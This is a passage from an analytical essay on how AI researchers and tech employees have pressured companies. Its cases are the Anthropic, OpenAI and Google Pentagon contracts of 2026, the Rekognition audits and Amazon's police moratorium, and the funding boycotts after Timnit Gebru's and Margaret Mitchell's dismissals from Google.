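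Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon carried out its second threat, designating the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California later found one version of the designation unconstitutional, but an appeals court upheld another in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's employees influenced its refusal. The company already had both limits in its contract and might have kept them without any pressure from staff. Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but she doesn't explain how. She writes that managers listen to researchers because the best ones are extremely scarce, and competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of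 millions of dollars. An executive who accepted the Pentagon's terms would have risked losing some of these people to a competitor.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, after publicly supporting Anthropic's two limits. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

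Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research institute LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. However, OpenAI published only a small part of the contract, so other clauses could weaken the guarantee. The backlash seems to have improved the terms without ending the agreement. Customers and employees protested in the same weeks, so the improvement can't be credited to employees alone.

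In March, a group that included OpenAI staff and 18 people from Google DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. They argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. The most prominent signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Microsoft filed a brief as a company, but Google did not.

### The agreement Google signed

Turner spent two months trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He also thought managers could weaken a large group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of $15 million, because the rest might back out once a few had accepted. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

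About 250 of Turner's colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. On March 17 Turner brought Dean a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts, enforced by a seven-member review body. Under the proposal, Pichai could overrule the body, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report that he had done so. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. Hassabis sent the proposal to policy staff, who expected to need months to answer. Meanwhile, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not accept such a deal.

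Turner also asked two researchers outside the company, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, to make public statements supporting Anthropic. Both had joined the KAIST boycott. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" at a conference in Paris, but according to Turner he never made the wider public statement they had discussed. The association that ran the conference promised to poll its members on a statement but did not. This is Turner's account, and Russell and Bengio may have had reasons they did not share with him. No outside campaign comparable to the academics' 2018 letter seems to have formed around Google's contract.

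On April 27 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

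By the next day, Google had confirmed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The agreement includes a statement that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Bullock and other experts considered these terms weaker than OpenAI's.

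| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse classified military work |
| Staff signatures | Nearly 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Resignations | About a dozen in May | At least three by late October |
| Reported value | $15 million over 18 months, with more expected | Up to $200 million |
| Google's response | Let the contract end and promised not to build AI weapons | Signed the agreement and kept it |

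The $200 million figure comes from a Reuters report on the Pentagon's deals with several AI companies, cited in International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

### Why the staff had less power in 2026

Refusing military work had become much riskier for Google by 2026. In 2018 it had lost a small contract and displeased some generals. Now it had just seen the government try to cut a competitor off from every defense contractor. In the replacement model, the cost of conceding to employees had grown from the value of one contract to perhaps all of Google's federal business, so even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

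Google also stood out less under this agreement than it had during Maven. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Journalists therefore had less reason to single out Google, and employees who wanted to leave for a competitor without such a contract had few options.

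Google had also made it harder to organize a protest. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said managers afterward shut down many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network. She thought layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees. One Google DeepMind researcher said some staff had not heard of the 2026 letter. It eventually collected about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter as many as in 2018.

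The employees also had less time in 2026. The Maven protesters had almost three months to embarrass Google over a contract that was due to expire. The 2026 letter appeared about a day before Google confirmed the agreement, so its signatories would have had to persuade the company to break a promise it had already made to the Pentagon. But Google has not changed course in the seven months since, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough.

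None of this shows that AI researchers in general have lost their influence. Curi found that a few top researchers had a great deal of influence at several AI companies. At Google, nobody at that level is known to have threatened to quit over the contract, so Turner's idea that a few irreplaceable people could have stopped it remains untested. Dean left on August 5, and Turner welcomed this as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes Dean's exit as part of wider problems at the laboratory.

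### Resignations and a union at Google DeepMind

The resignations of 2026 came one at a time over several months. In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned over the Pentagon contracts and wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). When Turner published his essay a few weeks later, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left because of the deal.

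Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She also objected to Project Nimbus, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), spoke to several other employees who had recently resigned or were about to.

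Resignations spread over half a year put less pressure on a company than the same number in one week, because managers can replace people one by one and news of each departure fades before the next. Employees who stay can act together more easily through a union. On November 12, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would be eligible to vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200 and expects a vote soon.

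The organizers want a contract that lets employees refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that helps governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on them. Many more employees might refuse if they could do so without losing their jobs. Google could still give the work to someone else, perhaps in California, where a London union has no say. The right would therefore have the most effect on projects that depend on skills concentrated in London.

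John Chadfield, a union official, complained that management had treated the talks held so far as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

### Delay or displacement

Some people credit the 2018 employee protest with keeping Google out of the weapons business for years. Others point to Maven's growth under Palantir and conclude that the protest only moved the work to another company. Both can be right, because the protest could have changed Google's conduct without stopping the Pentagon's project.

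Google's exit from Maven is the clearest success, and some effects lasted. Belfield wrote in 2020 that activists had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies, above all Google. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because of what had happened in 2018, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes. A former official told the newspaper that the Google signatures on Anthropic's legal brief had revived these worries. Google signed its agreement two months after OpenAI did, though it may have had other reasons for taking longer.

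By then most of the protest's effect on Google had worn off. Google had dropped its promise not to build AI weapons, and experts thought its agreement gave the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI's did. The protest delayed Google's involvement in war by several years, but it did very little, and possibly nothing, to stop the military from using AI to find targets.

Google's internal records could show how much the protest restrained the company between 2018 and 2025. If its reviewers rejected military contracts that Amazon or Microsoft then won, the AI principles probably changed what Google did. But if Google mostly turned down contracts it was unlikely to win, as with JEDI, it gave up much less business because of the principles than it seemed to.

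The Pentagon's records could settle whether the protest slowed Maven or only moved the work to another contractor. They should show when Maven's software reached analysts and how often it mislabeled objects, before and after Google left. If the new contractor kept to Google's schedule with similar accuracy, the protest did not slow Maven, but if the work fell a year behind, the employees delayed it by about that long. It would also help to know whether the new contractor started from Google's code or had to write its own.

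## The researchers' letter against Amazon's face recognition for police

In April 2019 a group of AI researchers asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its face recognition service, to police. Amazon continued for another 14 months, then paused police use of the service in June 2020, 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The researchers had little to withhold from Amazon, since most of those named in the press worked for universities or for its competitors. They did have evidence that the software made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

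### Measuring the errors

The evidence came from audits, in which outsiders test a company's product without its help. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru ran the first one on programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. According to MIT Media Lab, 79.6% of the faces in one of the usual test sets and 86.2% in another had light skin. Such a test can hide a serious fault, because if dark-skinned women make up 5% of the faces, a program that gets a third of them wrong loses less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

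Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women. They graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale and divided the faces into lighter and darker. About 45% of the people in the set were women, and 46% had darker skin.

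In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the worst product was wrong more than a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public, and all released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

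| Company | Named in first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Naming the companies seems to have worked. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. That is better evidence than the comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested in 2017 and which may have been improving as well. The auditors had not released their photographs, but a company could have rebuilt the set from the published description and tuned its product to it.

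This was also an easy concession, because a more accurate product is easier to sell. But IBM made its training data more varied by collecting photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-meant audits can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

### Amazon's reply and the letter

Raji and Buolamwini published the second audit in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called it misleading. He argued that the audit had tested the wrong thing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. Guessing someone's sex is facial analysis, but police use facial recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award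 Winner* reported that Michael Punke, Amazon's head of global public policy, said the company could not reproduce the results. Amazon did not raise its objections directly with the MIT researchers, according to a *New York Times* article reposted by Low (2019) in *Why AI Experts From Google, Facebook, Microsoft Urge Amazon To Stop Selling*.

Wood was right that the audit had not measured matching, and a product can be bad at one task and good at the other, but there was already some evidence about matching. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a collection of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them, according to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025). The errors disproportionately affected people of color. Late in 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms from across the industry and found that false matches were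 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. That result concerns the industry rather than Rekognition in particular, but it makes Wood's distinction much less reassuring.

The researchers published their letter on April 3, 2019. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that it began with about 25 signatories, including employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award a week earlier, signed it, as did Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and former principal scientist at Amazon. The list later grew to 78, according to Gebru's *Race and Gender* (2019). Gebru wrote the first draft with Margaret Mitchell, a colleague at Google, which dismissed Gebru the following year.

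Much of the letter defended the audit. In response to Wood, the signatories wrote that many researchers regard facial analysis and recognition as closely related, and that developers can use the same data to train both. They also warned that police might trust a computer's answer more than it deserved. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quotes their demand that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement because "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place".

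The signatories made a clear demand but did not say what they would do if Amazon refused. They did not threaten to boycott its conferences, turn down its grants or discourage students from working there. Amazon declined to comment on the letter and continued selling to police.

Around that time, Amazon announced that it would fund research on fairness in AI jointly with the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. Gebru called this part of a strategy to "capture and neutralize" critics, pointing out that the company had just tried to discredit two researchers who found unfairness in its product. Gebru was a party to the dispute, and the grants may have paid for good work. But they resemble the press releases that boycotted companies put out about their good deeds, because nobody had demanded either.

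### Staff, shareholders and the ACLU

Other groups had been pressing Amazon for almost a year before the researchers wrote. In May 2018 the ACLU published documents showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police in Orlando, Florida, and to the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. About 70 civil rights and community organizations, some shareholders, and hundreds of thousands of petition signers asked the company to stop, according to Privacy SOS. Employees then made the same request to chief executive Jeff Bezos. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, answered that he felt positive about the service's value to all its customers, including police, as Khalili reported in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*.

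A separate group of academics backed the employees in a letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Amazon Employees*. The same committee had supported Google's staff over Project Maven, and Bengio signed this letter too. The academics wanted Amazon to stop supplying face recognition to any part of government and to cancel its cloud contracts with Palantir, and they asked for ethical rules against turning such technology into weapons. They thought that even an accurate system for tracking everyone would be a grave threat, which is harder for a company to address with a software update than a complaint about error rates.

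In *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts Demanding Amazon Stop Selling*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the AI researchers' 2019 letter as "a new and uniquely authoritative voice" in the campaign. Amazon could say that civil-liberties lawyers did not understand machine learning, but it could hardly say that about Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter.

None of this persuaded Amazon in 2019. Orlando did give up its trial of Rekognition that July, but it did so because it lacked the equipment and bandwidth to run the software and had never managed a live test, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon Rekognition pilot program Orlando Florida law enforcement ended*.

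### Three companies in one week

CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reports that Jassy was still defending police use of Rekognition in February 2020. George Floyd died on May 25, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On May 27 Amazon's shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. On June 8 IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use on June 10, and Microsoft said shortly afterward that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law.

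Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not say why it acted when it did. In its short announcement, the company said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules, since Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge". Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal agencies' use of face recognition. The protests had prompted that bill too, so they were also indirectly behind the reason Amazon did give.

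The behavior of IBM and Microsoft is strong evidence that the 2019 letter was not the main cause of Amazon's retreat. The letter was addressed only to Amazon, but all three companies retreated within days of one another, and all three did so during the protests. IBM, which nobody had written to, went furthest by leaving the business altogether. It may have had the least to lose, since it still had the widest accuracy gap among the three companies covered by the first audit. Microsoft gave up less than it seemed to, because it had already turned down some police sales. In 2019 it had also supported a state bill to regulate the technology.

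Without the protests, Amazon would probably have kept its police customers and given them stricter rules. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that in early 2020, before the pause, it had been consulting police and civil society groups about tougher legal terms. The company had an interest in looking responsible to them, but the claim is plausible because AWS now has such terms.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the researchers. The protesters were angry about police violence, and police buy many other products from technology companies, including cloud storage. But the companies singled out face recognition, and the audits are the most likely reason. News reports attributed the pause to the software's errors on darker skin, and Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* mentioned the research that Amazon was still disputing. *Addressing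 Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) credits pressure from researchers, protesters and employees, without trying to separate their effects.

In June 2019, before the protests, Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, ruled out face recognition on its cameras for the time being. Civil rights groups had cited the first audit in their appeals to Axon. This suggests that the audits could influence a company without a national crisis, at least when it was not yet selling the product.

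The audits were probably necessary for the pause but not sufficient. Amazon would very likely have paused without Gebru and Mitchell's letter, because by June 2020 the audits were well known and the ACLU had been making the same demand for two years. The letter may still have helped by defending the audit when Amazon attacked it. If other experts had stayed silent, reporters might have treated the findings as one side of a technical dispute, which would have made them less useful a year later.

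### What the pause left out

Some advocacy groups dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, 2020). The ACLU welcomed it but wanted more, including an end to sales of Ring, Amazon's home-camera system (Security Sales & Integration, *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year*, 2020). On May 18, 2021, Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, again without giving a reason (AP, *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*). Amazon deserves credit for the extension, because the protests had died down and it could have let the pause lapse quietly.

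The pause is narrower than the first announcement suggested. Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of its face recognition, with exceptions for groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compares archived copies of Amazon's legal terms and shows that, about two weeks later, they limited the moratorium to criminal investigations.

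In January 2024 journalists discovered that the FBI was using Rekognition. The Justice Department described searching images for nudity, weapons and explosives, but did not mention faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether the company had blocked the FBI from the face-matching features. Amazon answered neither question, replying that nothing showed a violation.

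The moratorium was still in force in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. It bars "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but they can still use it to find missing people. The same terms require "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal cases to disclose that use to the public and to have a trained person make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties. Amazon would hardly need these conditions if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, so it may not cover federal investigators.

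Enforcement is another weakness. *Privacy in Responsible AI* found that Microsoft restricts access to some of its face recognition features, while anyone with an AWS account can use Rekognition. In 2026 leaked documents indicated that an Israeli military unit had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to analyze with Rekognition two years earlier. AWS said it could not see what customers did with its services, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. If so, Amazon presumably could not see whether a police department was breaking its contract by matching suspects' faces.

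The moratorium does not cover armies. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) describes a petition against face recognition sales to Israel that a group of Amazon employees started in November 2026. The academics who supported Amazon's staff in 2018 had asked for a ban covering all of government, which would have covered these sales, but the 2019 letter covered only law enforcement.

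### Police use in 2026

Police did not need Amazon, because specialist companies such as Clearview AI and NEC still sold them face recognition. According to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), the large companies also kept some of the business indirectly, by working with smaller suppliers and renting out the servers that police systems run on. Google had done much the same with Maven.

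The mistakes that the researchers had warned about continued after the pause. In 2026, the ACLU filed two lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). In Britain, civil-liberties groups wrote in August to object to Nottinghamshire police's plans to introduce live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

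Some American cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, have banned their police from using the technology. A department can't get around these bans by changing supplier. Congress has passed nothing similar, although Amazon originally gave it a year to act. In September 2026 a group of lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from using face recognition unless Congress explicitly allowed it, as Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

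## Refusing Google's money after Timnit Gebru's dismissal

Timnit Gebru, who wrote the first draft of the researchers' letter to Amazon, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru. In protest, scientists turned down Google's grants, sponsorship and invitations, and some stopped reviewing its papers. Google changed several internal procedures, but it had begun doing so before most of the funding refusals, and it never reinstated either woman. By the end of 2023, at least one group that had refused Google's money was taking it again.

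### How Gebru and Mitchell left

Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. The paper warned that these models could harm marginalized groups and the environment, and that their training data had become too large to document properly. Google already used one such model in its search engine.

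In November 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or take her name off it. She then emailed an internal mailing list to complain about Google's review of the paper and slow progress on diversity. Gebru says Google fired her for this email and that her managers called it "inconsistent with the duties of a manager", according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Google says she sent a list of conditions for staying and that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru denies that she offered to resign. In both accounts, Google chose not to try to keep her.

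Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on how to reduce the problems it described. He also complained that the authors had submitted it at short notice. Employees disputed this in a public letter, VentureBeat reported, saying that Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had approved the paper in September and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Managers gave the authors no written criticism and no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for over a month. The conference later accepted the paper. Google may hold its employees to a stricter standard than a conference does, but if it was worried only about missing references, it could have asked the authors to add them.

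Mitchell criticized Google's treatment of Gebru publicly and in an email to the company, and soon afterward lost access to her work account. Google fired her in February 2021, accusing her of several violations of its rules, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Times Higher Education. She had reportedly used automated scripts to look for emails showing how Google had mistreated Gebru, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). Mitchell may have broken the rules on data while collecting evidence of real mistreatment.

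### The petition and the reviewers

The first protest was an open letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees who had organized a worldwide walkout in 2018. The group asked Dean and the others responsible to explain their decision to the ethical AI team, and Google to explain it to the public. It also demanded an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". By December 4, two days after Gebru announced that Google had fired her, more than 1,400 people had signed, nearly 600 of them Google employees. By late March, almost 2,700 employees and over 4,300 other people had signed.

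Members of the ethical AI team separately demanded that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reinstate Gebru, according to *Google overhauls ethical AI team*. Reinstating her would have been much harder than giving an explanation, because Pichai would have had to overrule Dean and the other managers involved.

Within about a week, some computer scientists also started a small scientific boycott, announcing that they would not review Google's papers until the company changed its position on Gebru. Reviewers are volunteers, and Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization, so a large boycott could have caused serious delays.

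The boycott was hard to carry out, though. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so reviewers can't always tell which papers come from Google. When a reviewer refuses, the organizers can ask someone else. Any delay would also hurt the papers' authors, some of whom had probably signed the petition for Gebru. Nobody seems to have counted how many reviewers took part.

### Refusals of money and invitations

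FAccT, the conference to which Gebru had submitted the disputed paper, suspended Google's sponsorship on February 26, 2021, according to Collective Action in Tech. The conference covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, who helped manage its sponsorship, told VentureBeat that having Google as a sponsor that year "would not be in the best interests of the community".

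Gebru had helped found FAccT and Mitchell was one of its program chairs that year, so the organizers were responding to how Google had treated their own colleagues. Ekstrand said that Gebru had no part in the decision. FAccT did not ask Google to do anything, and Google could apply again the next year on the same terms as other sponsors. Inside Higher Ed reported that Google's researchers could still attend and present their work. The organizers would not say how much money was involved or whether they had returned any.

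In early March, Google Walkout tried to spread the refusals by asking universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted research integrity standards enforced by outsiders. It also asked conferences to reject sponsorship from companies that retaliated against researchers, and to stop reviewing papers that corporate lawyers had edited. Reuters had just reported a Google researcher's complaint about "deeply insidious" changes by the company's legal team.

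No university is known to have stopped taking Google's money in response, but a few individuals acted. A CNN report, republished as KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, describes four of them. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, and one other academic withdrew from an invitation-only Google robotics workshop in March. Kress-Gazit complained that nobody had yet apologized to Gebru and Mitchell. Vijay Chidambaram, who studies data storage at the University of Texas at Austin and received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would not seek more until the company changed.

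Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada, gave up the most. In November 2020 he applied for a Google award to study how companies use AI designed to detect people's emotions, partly because he thought Google was building an excellent ethics team. Google offered him $60,000 on March 10, and he turned it down within days "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". He was willing to work with Google again once its leaders had "addressed the harms they've caused" and committed to supporting critical research.

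Stark pointed out that many researchers could not afford to turn down a grant. His department had enough money without it. A Google spokesperson said that the company had made more than 6,500 research grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to decline one.

On May 10, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced that they were ending Google's sponsorship of their organizations "until Google addresses the harm they've caused". Black in AI, which Gebru had helped found, and Queer in AI support Black and queer researchers in AI. Widening NLP does similar work in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The three organizations also objected to the dismissal of April Christina Curley, a Black recruiter who said Google fired her for calling out racism.

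The three groups asked Google to allow research critical of its products, hire a wider range of people, and respect Indigenous and minority communities' data. They also invited Google's leaders to a meeting. Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 the previous year, according to a *Wired* report cited by The Next Web. None of the three groups had rejected a corporate sponsor before.

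That autumn Gebru urged AnitaB.org, which runs a large annual gathering for women in computing, to reconsider its sponsors. Supporters started a petition, *We call on AnitaB.org to reconsider sponsorships and partnerships!*, which attracted only 469 signatures. The petition lists Women in Machine Learning as another group that had ended its relationship with Google.

The big conferences did not refuse Google's money. ICML, one of the largest, told CNN that it was still open to sponsorship from Google. Google was also a top-level sponsor of the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in the disputed paper's field, according to ACL's *List of Sponsors* (2021).

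### What Google changed

Pichai apologized because the way Gebru left had made some employees question their place at Google. The company also ran an internal investigation and announced the results on the day it fired Mitchell. That month it put the ethical AI team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in a reorganization that affected about 100 engineers in ten teams.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) lists further changes made "after a prominent researcher left Google". The company revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent. It appointed personnel specialists to examine sensitive departures and more than doubled the team that tries to keep employees from leaving. Croak's organization was "growing to 200 experts", but Google had formed it by merging dozens of existing teams, so the total does not show how many people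 Google hired.

| Demand | Made by | Google's response | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate Gebru | Ethical AI team members | Put the team under Croak | No |
| Explain the decision on the paper | Petition | Dean gave reasons in an email to staff | Partly |
| Guarantee research integrity and academic freedom | Petition | Revised its internal review of papers | Procedural concession |
| Accept standards that outsiders enforce | Google Walkout | Kept the review inside the company | No |
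| Address the harm done | Stark and the three groups | Pichai apologized for the effect on employees | Mostly not |
| Hire and support a wider range of people | The three groups | Enlarged its retention team | Partly |
| Meet the groups' leaders | The three groups | None made public | Unknown |

Google's concessions were mostly procedural. A more consistent review process could help future authors, who might at least receive written criticism. But managers could still block a paper, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

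The refusals of money also probably came too late to cause these changes. Google finished its investigation and reorganized the ethics team before FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, before Stark declined his grant, and about three months before the three groups' announcement. The petition, the press coverage and the anger among employees came early enough to have had an effect. Members of Congress had also written to Google about Gebru. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, since Google described the larger retention team as part of its existing racial equity commitments.

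Later refusals may still have added to the pressure. At a staff meeting that spring, an employee asked Dean about outside researchers who now planned to read Google's papers "with more skepticism". Dean answered that the best way to regain trust was to keep publishing excellent work, including on responsible AI. He was clearly aware of the damage, but did not offer outsiders any say in what Google published.

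Samy Bengio resigned in April. He had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, and the reorganization had reduced his responsibilities. His farewell email did not mention either of them, according to Fortune's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021).

### Research on ethics at Google since 2021

Google kept publishing research on the harms of AI. Its 2021 papers included work on the environmental impact of large models, one of the subjects of the disputed paper. In 2022, its researchers wrote about gender bias and cultural differences in attitudes to AI, according to Google Research. But Google could allow research on these subjects without allowing criticism of its products. A better test would be whether it lets employees publish a paper that finds serious faults in Gemini.

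In 2021 a committee of senior executives also ruled that Google could continue research on large language models "cautiously" but should not launch one without a full review under its AI principles. The ruling addressed the subject of the paper more directly than the personnel changes did. But the executives kept control of the decision, and Google could change the principles, as it did in 2025.

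It is unclear how much of the 2021 reform has survived. Google reviews papers internally, so outsiders seldom learn what managers have blocked or why. The company also has more reason to be protective now, because language models were once a component of its search engine and are now among its most important products. Dean, who defended the decision on Gebru's paper, has since left to start his own company, according to Tech Brew.

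### Why conferences find it hard to refuse sponsors

FAccT's accounts show why few conferences followed its example. In 2022 it spent $786,500 and collected only $187,000 in registration fees. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which the conference's executive committee commissioned, that sponsors gave $365,000. Without sponsors, the fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of the $386,500 needed for the venue, streaming and other essentials. FAccT's parent association also gave a one-time grant of $223,000 that year, but the conference could not count on getting it again.

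Much of the other spending helped people who could not otherwise attend. FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, more than it collected in fees. If it had refused all corporate money, students from poorer countries might have been unable to come, even though professors with travel budgets still could have.

FAccT rejected Google again in 2022. Its steering committee voted to turn down Google and Meta as sponsors but accepted $75,000 each from Amazon, Sony AI and DeepMind. DeepMind was then a separate laboratory from Google, but Alphabet owned both. DeepMind had also remained a sponsor in 2021, when FAccT suspended Google. Alphabet therefore still supplied about a fifth of FAccT's sponsorship money in 2022.

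Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes would punish whichever companies had been in the news and approve others with similar conduct. They considered writing detailed rules but expected endless arguments about their interpretation. A company that passed might also advertise its approval as proof of good behavior. They preferred to judge sponsors against the conference's broad goals and to announce that accepting money did not mean endorsing the sponsor.

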